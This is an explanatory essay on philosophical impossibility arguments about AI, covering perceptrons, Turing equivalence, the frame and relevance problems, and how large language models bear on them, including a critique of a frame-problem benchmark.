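# Impossibility arguments about AI and how they fared from symbolic programs to large language models

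## What would it take to show that no computer could do something?

An impossibility argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that machines cannot do a particular thing, or be a particular kind of thing, however long engineers work at it. Such arguments are older than computers. In 1637 Descartes allowed that someone might build a machine that utters words, but he found it inconceivable that it could arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) opens with this passage because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now seem to do what Descartes ruled out.

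Impossibility arguments about AI have targeted the digital computer since the 1960s. Some critics asked how a program could find the few facts that matter to its task among all those it holds (philosophers call this the frame problem). The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that computation could capture reasoning to the best explanation, and others denied that a computer's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them. More recently, researchers have published proofs that nobody can guarantee alignment, meaning that an AI system will act safely and pursue what its designers or users intend. AI researchers have also changed their methods twice, from hand-written rules to neural networks and from small networks to very large ones. These changes make it possible to check the arguments in a way the earlier critics could not, because an argument about every computer should apply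 to the new machines as well as it did to the old ones.

### One design or every design

An architecture-general argument reaches a conclusion about every computing system, whatever its design. A current example is *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which argues that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence, roughly the general intelligence of a human being. Landgrebe and Smith reason that a computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. But human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social world, and mathematics can model such systems only in part. They conclude that nobody will ever have the model that the program would need. They call the claim "modal and universal", and its central premise is not about rules, neurons or chips.

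In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, can compute. The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, no choice of weights makes it output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. To output 1 when either input alone is 1, it needs $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0, which must not exceed the threshold, so $t \geq 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

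Minsky and Papert's proof is sound, but it applies only to networks with one layer. A network with two units between its inputs and output, one that detects "at least one input is on" and one that detects "both are on", can tell when exactly one input is on by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Minsky and Papert can also be read as claiming that perceptron-like systems could not cope with complex functions at any available size, even with more layers. The proof does not support that broader claim, which is a hunch about a whole family of designs.

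The philosopher Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism*, reduces many of these arguments to a template: "People ψ. Computers will never ψ." Here ψ stands for some ability, and the conclusion is that AI is impossible. For years critics used winning at chess as the example, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Miłkowski finds the premise about computers hard to take seriously without a formal proof. That is a little harsh, since an informal argument can be good, but the chess premise seems to have rested mostly on nobody having seen how a computer could win.

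### Three ways of building AI

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, consists of programs that apply explicit rules to sentence-like representations. The Logic Theorist of 1956, an early success, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and found a simpler proof for one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. The programmer chooses the symbols and the permitted steps in such a program. If a task depends on the fact that painting a cup does not move it, somebody has to supply that fact or a rule that yields it.

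Connectionism is an approach to studying the mind and building AI with neural networks, which learn by adjusting the weights of their connections. The idea goes back to 1943 and became a serious rival to the symbolic approach in the 1980s. Each node in a network takes a weighted sum of the activity of the nodes that feed it, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on. Instead of a person writing rules, a learning algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In the 1980s, researchers built such networks to model particular abilities, such as recognising objects or understanding sentences.

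A large pretrained model is a very large neural network that developers first train on broad data, such as internet text, and then adapt to tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, an LLM's one objective is to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", it should learn to favour "be". Pretraining, often on trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the network's weights further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of alternative answers.

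Training a language model to predict tokens explains how its weights came to have their values, but doesn't settle what a network with those weights computes. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. They accept that one can sometimes derive limits from a design before any training, and they cite theorems of that kind, but to learn what a trained model can do, one usually has to study it.

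Most LLMs are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which at first takes no account of the neighbouring words. The network multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

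$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, write it out token by token, which is easier to follow. Token $i$ gets a score for each token $j$, namely $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

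$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The output for token $i$ is then the weighted sum of values $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In a language model, $j$ runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

In the phrase "muddy river bank", suppose the query of "bank" yields scores of 0 for "muddy", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank" itself (all numbers here are invented). The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Suppose the values have one coordinate for water and one for money, though real models rarely have coordinates so easy to label: (1, 0) for "muddy", (3, 0) for "river" and (1, 1) for "bank". The weighted mix is about (2.3, 0.2), nearly all water. In "local savings bank", the same matrices could give "savings" the high weight, and the result would lean towards money. The transformer adds the mix to the token's old vector, passes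 the sum through a small feedforward network, and repeats the process in each layer. The original design ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer.

The matrices stay fixed after training, but the model computes new mixing weights for each text. No programmer lists in advance which words are relevant to which others.

### What the three have in common

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. He argued that such machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure a person could carry out with pencil and paper, and almost everyone since has agreed. He also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine's table. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is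 limited.

Symbolic programs fit this description, and so do the neural networks at issue here. Today's LLMs run on digital computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that every neural network ever physically built has done so, though Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was, as Miłkowski mentions, analog. An LLM's arithmetic consists of multiplying, adding, taking exponentials and rounding, all of which a person could do on paper given enough time. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything an LLM can.

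Whether the converse holds, that a transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can, depends on the assumptions. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer with realistic, low precision can simulate a Turing machine by writing out each step as a token, up to any time limit chosen in advance, provided that its depth and width grow slowly with that limit. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if the prompt includes a description of the right Turing machine. But in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make different assumptions about how a transformer handles long inputs. They prove that no fixed transformer of finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, because rounding eventually makes its record of where each symbol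 stands too imprecise. They also show that this obstacle disappears when the transformer works inside an agent, a loop with an external memory and simple tools. For any Turing machine, there is an agent that computes the same thing.

None of this changes the upper bound, which is what matters for an argument meant to cover every architecture. Suppose such an argument assumes only that computers compute nothing beyond what a Turing machine can compute. That is true of both the Logic Theorist and the newest LLM. If an LLM does the supposedly impossible thing, the argument contains a mistake. A defender may reply that the argument was never about machines like LLMs, but then one of its premises was about a particular design.

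Computability alone gives only weak grounds for claiming that a computer cannot have a particular ability. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some generous length, say $10^{20}$ bits, along with what a given person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a Turing machine could in principle use it to pass any conversational test of that length. An impossibility argument about such a test therefore needs a further claim, for instance that every program able to pass it would need absurd amounts of time or memory, or that no feasible amount of data would teach a machine the ability. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large share of the case against language models rests on the claim about data. Claims about learning tend to assume a particular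 kind of learner and a particular kind of data, so a change of design is more likely to undermine them.

### Four kinds of claim

Turing's equivalence concerns which functions a machine can compute, not how it computes them. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this with bubble sort and merge sort, which take different steps to sort a list but always give the same answer. Someone who cares about the steps can consistently treat two machines differently even if their outputs match, so how much a new design matters depends on what the critic was claiming.

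A performance claim is about what a system can or cannot do. Descartes made one about conversation.

An explanatory claim is about what kind of theory can explain human thought. A computer's success at a task need not settle such a claim, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without showing how Kasparov chose his moves.

A constitutive claim is about whether a system really means, understands or thinks, regardless of how it behaves. The philosopher John Searle holds a pure form of such a claim. According to Aaronson, Searle has made clear that if his best friend turned out to have a microchip instead of a brain, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person.

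A guarantee claim is about what anyone can prove or certify about a system in advance. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence correctly in every case, and notes that its results are not an argument against progress in AI. Undecidability is only one source of such results. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts impossibility theorems by five mechanisms, including tradeoffs between goals that can't be satisfied together, and intractability, where a solution exists but takes too much computation to find.

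People switch between these claims. Aaronson complains that critics often declare that a machine could not really think, then support this with a list of things it will never do, such as composing symphonies or falling in love. Often nobody asks what these critics would say if a program did everything on the list.

### Four tests

The design test is whether a premise depends on a feature of one design. The theorem about arithmetic and single transformers has such a premise, so it does not apply to a transformer with an added memory and tools. Sometimes the dependence is hard to see because only one design was worth discussing when the critic wrote.

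The existence test is whether the argument would also rule out something that exists, including people. For example, an argument that no physical process could feasibly produce a system with human-level language would rule us out, since evolution is a physical process and it produced us. Guerzhoy notes that one could still keep the argument by calling our existence an exponentially unlikely accident, which is consistent but hard to accept.

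Landgrebe and Smith avoid this trap, at least at first. They agree that the brain is physical, and they do not claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. They argue that we have no way to get the equations and starting conditions for some $10^{26}$ interacting particles. But nobody wrote down equations for English grammar before LLMs learned to produce mostly correct sentences, so the argument also needs a premise about what training can achieve. Their premise is that good results on training data guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution, and human life keeps changing the distribution. They are right about the guarantee, but its absence does not prove that a machine will fail, and people too learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without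 preparation. It can, but their mathematics does not explain why a brain should manage this and a trained machine never could.

The scope test asks whether the conclusion is that no method works for every system, or that no system works. It is easy to confuse the two. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, yet anyone can see that a program without loops or other repetition halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI always meets a given standard for its outputs. They add that engineers can build an unlimited number of AIs that provably meet it, by combining parts whose behaviour they have already proved. (Both results take for granted that someone has managed to write the standard down.)

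The evidence test is whether any performance could count against the argument. For constitutive and guarantee claims the answer may properly be no, in which case better AI neither refutes nor confirms them. For a performance claim, a "no" is a serious fault. Landgrebe and Smith are in an awkward position here. They object, with some reason, to the benchmarks that developers cite. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test that one of its strong models often failed, 59.4% had material flaws, and several developers' models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken test is no evidence that AI is impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed data that no one can optimise for, because, they say, machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. That is a fair test to propose,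 though a few paragraphs earlier they were confident that nobody could design such an evaluation. Novelty alone is no barrier, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that LLMs produce text found nowhere in their training data. It remains open how reliably models handle situations very different from those in their training data.

### What can happen to an argument

When AI methods change, one of four things can happen to an old impossibility argument. A counterexample may refute it, as Deep Blue did for chess. It may turn out to apply only to an abandoned design, as with the proof about single-layer perceptrons, which is still correct although nobody now tries to build general AI out of them. Its supporters may restate it for the new design, but then they must defend the new premise separately, because the old defence does not automatically carry over. Or the change may not affect it, as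 with Searle's verdict on the friend with the microchip, in which case the new machines provide no evidence for or against it.

Claims in the same paper can meet different fates. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and got wrong completions. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM". Within the year GPT-3 could do such sums, a counterexample that refuted the prediction, as Guerzhoy recounts. But Bender and Koller had also argued that training on the form of language alone cannot, in principle, lead a system to learn meaning. If that is a claim about what meaning is, correct sums cannot refute it.

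## Did the frame problem go away when AI stopped using logic?

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to write down in mathematical logic what a program would need to know in order to plan. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it. They wanted to prove that this person would then be in conversation, but their first premises did not rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish. So they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Every further action would need more premises like that, and they called this difficulty the frame problem.

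Philosophers soon borrowed the name for a bigger question, the relevance problem, which is how a system finds what matters to its task when anything it knows might matter. A person who knows millions of things can usually pick out the few she needs within a second or two, and it is not obvious how a machine could do the same. The technical frame problem is narrower. It is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

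### Counting what does not change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the technical problem with two formulas. The first states that object x has colour c after Paint(x, c), and the second that x is at position p after Move(x, p). Suppose object A is red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can tell that A is now blue and in the garden, but the two formulas imply only that it is in the garden. It could be any colour, because the formulas don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

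The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. Two are enough here: moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. But most actions change few properties, so with M actions and N properties the number of frame axioms approaches M × N. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track has 10,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes three properties, 150 of those pairs are effects, and the programmer has to write frame axioms for the other 9,850. Adding one more property, such as whether an object is wet or dry, may require nearly 50 more.

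Going through every frame axiom is manageable in a very simple world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), mentions the early robot Shakey, whose surroundings were so bare that it could do this. For more complex worlds, researchers want a general default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. They call this the common sense law of inertia.

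Classical logic cannot express such a default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a program concludes that an object kept its colour when it was moved, that conclusion stands even after somebody adds that the new position is inside a pot of paint. In the 1980s researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion provisionally and withdraw it when given more information. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, the program in effect assumes as few abnormal events as the known facts allow. An unexpected change counts as abnormal, so the program assumes by default that things stay as they were.

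Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, observed that researchers had studied nonmonotonic logics closely but had mostly not checked whether they gave the expected answers in practical cases. They supplied one such case, now known as the Yale shooting problem. In the version on the University of Texas at Austin's teaching page *Yale Shooting Problem*, loading a gun makes it loaded, and shooting a person with a loaded gun makes that person dead. The person is alive at the start, and somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots.

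Everyone expects the person to die. That story contains one departure from inertia after the loading, when the person goes from alive to dead. But a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the shot does nothing, also contains exactly one. A logic that only minimises the number of abnormal changes ranks the two stories equally, so it cannot conclude that the person dies. People prefer the first story because the shot explains the death, while nothing explains the unloading.

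One successful repair is due to the logician Raymond Reiter. For each property, the programmer writes a single statement that lists every way an action can bring it about or end it. For colour, with painting as the only action that affects it, the statement is

$$\text{Colour}(x,c)\text{ after }a \iff a=\text{Paint}(x,c)\ \text{ or }\ \big[\text{Colour}(x,c)\text{ before }a\ \text{ and }\ a\text{ does not paint }x\big]$$

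Moving is not on the list of actions that change A's color, so A stays blue on its way to the garden. Waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. The household robot now needs about 200 such statements instead of nearly 10,000 frame axioms. The drawback is that each list has to be complete, so anyone who later thinks of the pot of paint must rewrite the statement about color.

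A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, chance outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Several solutions now do this well enough for logic-based AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Logicians dealt with it using logic, and AI's later move to other methods had little to do with it.

Fodor pointed out that the solutions take a sensible list of properties for granted. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Logic can represent fridgeons in one line, but it is hard to say why a sensible list of properties leaves them out. A symbolic program leaves them out because the programmer never thought of including them. This works,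 but it means that a person has made part of the selection before the program starts.

### From side effects to relevance

Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

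Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb also explodes.

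Better logic would not obviously have saved R2D1. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky's point that in a logical system every added axiom permits more theorems and never removes any. Adding axioms about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems and produce further ones about their irrelevance. Better knowledge would not have been enough either. Dennett imagines R1D1 with the correct probability for every effect of its actions, including 0.997 for the bomb staying on the wagon, but it would still have to find that number among all the others in time. He wanted "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first examining what it will ignore.

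Programmers of symbolic systems could save a great deal of computing with a method that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard and leaves the rest of its database alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has a false belief about where the spoon is. Fodor called the problem of how the robot could ever establish that it had revised everything that needed revising "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

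If the robot is to consider only what is relevant, the programmer must also give it rules for working out which situation it is in, because relevance depends on the job. When the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. When it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, saw an infinite regress here. To recognise the situation as tea-making, the program must pick out certain features, such as the kettle and the time of day, and treat them as significant. But which features are significant depends on a broader context, which the program must also recognise by its features.

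The regress is a good argument against a program that can only identify a context by applying a rule to features that an earlier rule has selected. A programmer can stop the regress by fixing the outermost context in advance, as early AI did when it kept to chess and toy worlds of blocks, but a program built this way can't cope with an open-ended range of situations. People can, so in them the regress must stop somewhere, and it does not seem to stop with a final rule. Dreyfus thought so too. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. His regress is therefore an argument about one way of building minds, even though he aimed it at AI in general.

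Others thought the critics were asking too much, and that a robot that sometimes forgets the spoon is no worse than we are. People also overlook consequences they had enough information to foresee. Novice chess players do this, and Dennett mentions how often someone moving a piano has to turn back halfway up the stairs. A thinker with limited time can do no better than use shortcuts that mostly work, an idea known as bounded rationality.

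Fodor replied that limiting the search does not explain where to put the limit. If a robot is to consider only some of its beliefs, something must determine which ones, and that was the original question. He is right that "use shortcuts" is not yet an explanation. But the reply from bounded rationality does lower the standard a machine has to meet. The machine needs a limit about as good as ours, rather than a guarantee that it has revised every belief that needed revising, and such a limit might come from experience and have no principle behind it. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation of the frame problem. They think his concerns are worth addressing but advise against taking the problem too seriously as he framed it.

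Fast search does not solve the relevance problem either, because a system must still work out what, of all things, to look up. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, because it has indexed them beforehand. This shows that a system can search everything it stores without going through it item by item, but in this case a person still has to choose the words "banana" and "mandolin" and type them in.

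Minsky and Roger Schank tried to set the boundary with stereotypes. Their programs stored "frames" or "scripts" that specified what to expect and attend to in typical situations. Dennett found that such programs behaved naturally when events matched the stereotypes, but like misled insects when events did not, and a designer then had to patch them. He thought this would continue until the programs could learn from their errors without a designer's help.

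### Networks that learn what goes with what

Two movements of the 1980s and early 1990s dropped the database of sentences. One was situated robotics, associated with Rodney Brooks, whose robots reacted directly to their surroundings and stored no description that needed updating. The technical frame problem does not arise for such robots. But Dreyfus judged that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded to a few fixed features of the environment and not to its changing significance.

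The other movement was connectionism, which looked more promising because its networks learned. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units represents a thing, and the same units help represent many other things. Similar things get similar patterns, so what a network learns about cups also affects how it handles mugs, without a rule that mentions mugs. Connectionists hoped that the representations themselves would capture what is relevant to what, without anyone having to specify it separately.

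A scale model shows why this was attractive. If you put a toy battery and a toy bomb on a toy wagon and pull the wagon out of a toy room, the bomb comes out too. Nobody has to deduce that it will or write a frame axiom about the walls. A representation is called intrinsic if, like this model, its own structure obeys the same constraints as the thing it represents. If a network's patterns were intrinsic, the network would not have to deduce most of what R1D1 laboriously proved.

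Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, doubted that this hope was justified. They granted that distributed representations looked promising in this respect, but questioned whether such networks could encode and process realistic amounts of human knowledge, which is vast and has a complex structure. They also doubted that anyone could sufficiently scale up the models that connectionists said represented structured information effectively. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science. A year earlier, Haselager (1997), in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, had found both the pessimism about classical AI and the optimism about connectionism unjustified.

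This was a fair assessment in 1998. Demonstrations then used miniature domains that researchers had made by hand. Another weakness was that designers chose the networks' inputs. A designer who gives a network thirty input units, one for each feature she considers important, has already solved most of its relevance problem. The network learns how to weigh those features, but it cannot discover that a thirty-first would have been useful.

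Still, Haselager and Van Rappard's doubt was about scale. They did not claim to have found a size beyond which distributed representations must fail, and they could hardly have known how a network trained on trillions of words would perform.

### What a large model does about relevance

The relevance problem arises for an LLM with three kinds of information: the text in its context window, what it learned in training, and information found in neither.

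An LLM processes the text in its prompt using attention, an operation that computes new mixing weights for each token from the tokens before it. Standard attention scores each token against itself and every earlier token, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ scores for a text of $n$ tokens. That is 500,500 scores for a thousand tokens and about five billion for a hundred thousand, and the model repeats this many times across its layers. Dennett wanted a system that does not choose by exhaustive consideration, but an LLM exhaustively considers the text in its prompt. It avoids R2D1's failure because each score takes only a few multiplications, whereas R2D1 needed a proof, and because the hardware computes very many scores at once.

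Ignoring something, for an LLM, means giving it a small weight. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, however, so small weights can add up. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and each of $n$ irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The relevant token's share of the total is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n}$$

The relevant token's share is about 60 per cent with 100 irrelevant tokens and about 1.5 per cent with 10,000. In the second case, its score would have to rise to about 9.2 to bring its share back up to half. This calculation shows how irrelevant text, even when true, could interfere with a model's use of a relevant fact in its prompt. It does not prove that long texts must confuse an LLM, because training can produce larger gaps between scores and a model has many attention operations across its layers.

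What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, not in a list of sentences it has to search. The weights that encode what it learned about teacups also encode much else, and the model uses them in the ordinary course of computing the next token. In a network of a given size, this takes the same amount of arithmetic however much the network has learned. The picture that made the problem look intractable, a robot checking an enormous database every time it moves a motor, therefore does not fit. Training also provides an answer of sorts to Fodor's question about where to draw the boundary, because it adjusts the weights until the text that usually matters in a given context has the most influence on the prediction. But no one wrote down a principle for drawing the boundary, and one can't be inferred from the weights with any confidence.

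Someone or something still has to fetch facts that are in neither the prompt nor the weights, such as this morning's road closures or the contents of a company's files. The user may paste in the documents she thinks important, and so do part of the selecting herself. A search program may add passages that resemble the question, which helps only if what matters resembles the question. Or the model may work as an agent and write its own search queries, in which case it has to come up with "banana" and "mandolin" itself. Its learned associations are well suited to suggesting queries, but neither a model nor a person is guaranteed to look for a fact whose importance nothing in the situation suggests.

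Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested large language models on the frame problem by asking them to act as a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, train delays, and mimosa in bloom in a park. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts affected the route and which the guide could ignore. The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

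This second step is the best part of the design because it makes the café and the train delays relevant, when they hardly mattered at first. A model that had sorted the facts by relevance only at the start would go wrong.

Oka gave the task to 13 models five times each, without examples. Each answer could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to new facts, for a maximum of 60.

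| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi 3, stored at lower precision | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 |

The four large commercial models scored well above all the small ones. Instruction tuning also helped, at least for the larger of the two Llama sizes, raising the 3B model's score from 5.4 to 27.8. o3 again came first in a companion task, which concerned meaning more than relevance and involved an invented object called a "kluben".

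One problem with the scoring is that ChatGPT 4o did all of it and was also one of the 13 models tested. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, but ChatGPT 4o could still have favored answers that resembled its own. The scores also seem inconsistent. According to Oka, the two versions of Phi 3 gave answers with identical content, yet one set scored 28 and the other 19. If answers with the same content can differ by nine points, the order of the top four models, which are less than thirteen points apart, does not mean much. This objection does not apply to the gap between those four and Phi 1.

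A deeper weakness is that Oka supplied the ten facts in advance and told the models to sort them. R1 was never given a short list that included the bomb and asked which facts mattered. R2D1 was rather good at labelling implications and might have done well on this test if it had only ten to label. The prompt also contains no map, so the points for finding the best route can only have rewarded routes that sounded plausible. A harder test would give a model an ordinary job and a very large amount of material containing the decisive fact, without mentioning relevance.

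Everyday use comes closer to that than Oka's test does. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get a piano upstairs will read about the width of the staircase and the weight of the piano, though the question mentioned neither. Dennett retells a puzzle of McCarthy's in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and an annoying solver keeps proposing bridges and helicopters because nobody said there were none. LLMs do not usually behave like that solver. (The puzzle itself is famous enough to be in their training data, so it is a poor test by now, but the same holds for questions that nobody has asked before.)

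If the claim was that no computer could respond sensibly to an open-ended range of contexts unless a programmer had listed what matters in each, it is false. Haselager and Van Rappard's doubts about scale have not held up either, at least for performance. But LLMs avoid Dreyfus's regress because they are not systems of explicit relevance rules, so they do not show that such a system could have worked.

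### Can an algorithm deal with a world that nobody has formalised?

Some researchers hold that moving from logic to neural networks makes no difference. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can do what a bacterium does when it picks out what matters in its surroundings. Their co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, had earlier introduced the term "relevance realization" for this ability. The paper's argument explicitly covers neural networks and is the most general current version of the relevance problem.

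They start by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as chess, somebody has already defined the possible situations, the available moves and the goal. Organisms live in a large world, where problems are ill-defined, clues are scarce and ambiguous, and new situations keep arising. An algorithm, they say, operates in a small world by definition, because it manipulates symbols within a formal frame that comes from outside. An organism has to turn the large world into a small one before it can reason about anything, and they call this step relevance realization.

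Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm could not take that step. The features that might be relevant in a large world form no definite collection, so nobody can specify them in advance as a mathematical set. Relevant features also have nothing in common across situations that could support a general definition. And if a program treats the choice of what to consider as another search problem, that search needs its own limits, and setting those is a further search problem. This is Dreyfus's regress, applied to every algorithm rather than only to programs with explicit rules. Since organisms do manage to realise relevance, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms are not fundamentally algorithmic.

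They anticipate two replies. The first is that a reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, does assess the outcomes of its actions. They answer that it assesses them against a target someone else has set and has no motive of its own. The second is that one could give a program several frames and rules for switching between them, which they say is just a bigger frame.

The weak point is the notion of a predefined frame. An LLM's token vocabulary and training objective are fixed in advance, but they do not amount to a fixed list of problems. The 26 letters of the English alphabet were settled long before anyone used them to write about quantum mechanics or television. A predefined input format therefore does not imply that someone has predefined which features of the world an algorithm can respond to. Jaeger and colleagues extend their argument to machine learning,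 where they say the framing is indirect and implicit. But if "implicit" covers anything that training on a large part of the internet can teach, the frame is no longer small in any sense that limits what the system can do.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Jaeger and colleagues may be right that nobody can write a universal formal theory of relevance, one that picks out the relevant features in every possible situation. But an AI system only needs to do tolerably well in the situations it meets. No organism has a universal solution either, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar sometimes finds poison. Jaeger and colleagues support the stronger conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, asking whether it is surprising that the world resists complete formalisation if mathematics does. Perhaps it isn't, but a procedure can work well in a domain that no theory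 fully captures, as most procedures do.

Their favourite example is a problem for their argument. A bacterium, as they describe it, changes how often it alters its swimming direction, so that it generally moves towards nutrients and away from toxins. It has no awareness, very little flexibility, and no way to learn new responses except through natural selection over generations. They still count this as relevance realization. Yet a short program can follow the same rule by comparing the nutrient concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, and changing direction less often if it is rising. The individual bacterium inherited its frame from ancestors that survived. If a frame that selection built into an organism counts as the organism's own, they need a further reason to deny that a frame that training built into a network is the network's own.

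Jaeger and colleagues have a further reason. A living thing constantly produces and repairs itself, and it can die, so things can be good or bad for it. This gives it goals that nobody assigned. They argue that nothing can be relevant to an algorithm because it has nothing at stake.

This is a serious point, but it shifts the question from what algorithms can compute to whose goals they serve. Something can be relevant to a task without mattering to whoever performs it. A reference librarian can find the right book on beekeeping for a reader without caring about bees, because the reader's purpose determines which book is right. Likewise, a machine might become excellent at finding what matters to its user even if nothing matters to the machine. Dennett's robots show that the relevance problem arises even without real stakes. R1's designers gave it the job of looking after itself, and it would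 have had the same difficulty with the wagon if it had been rescuing someone else's battery.

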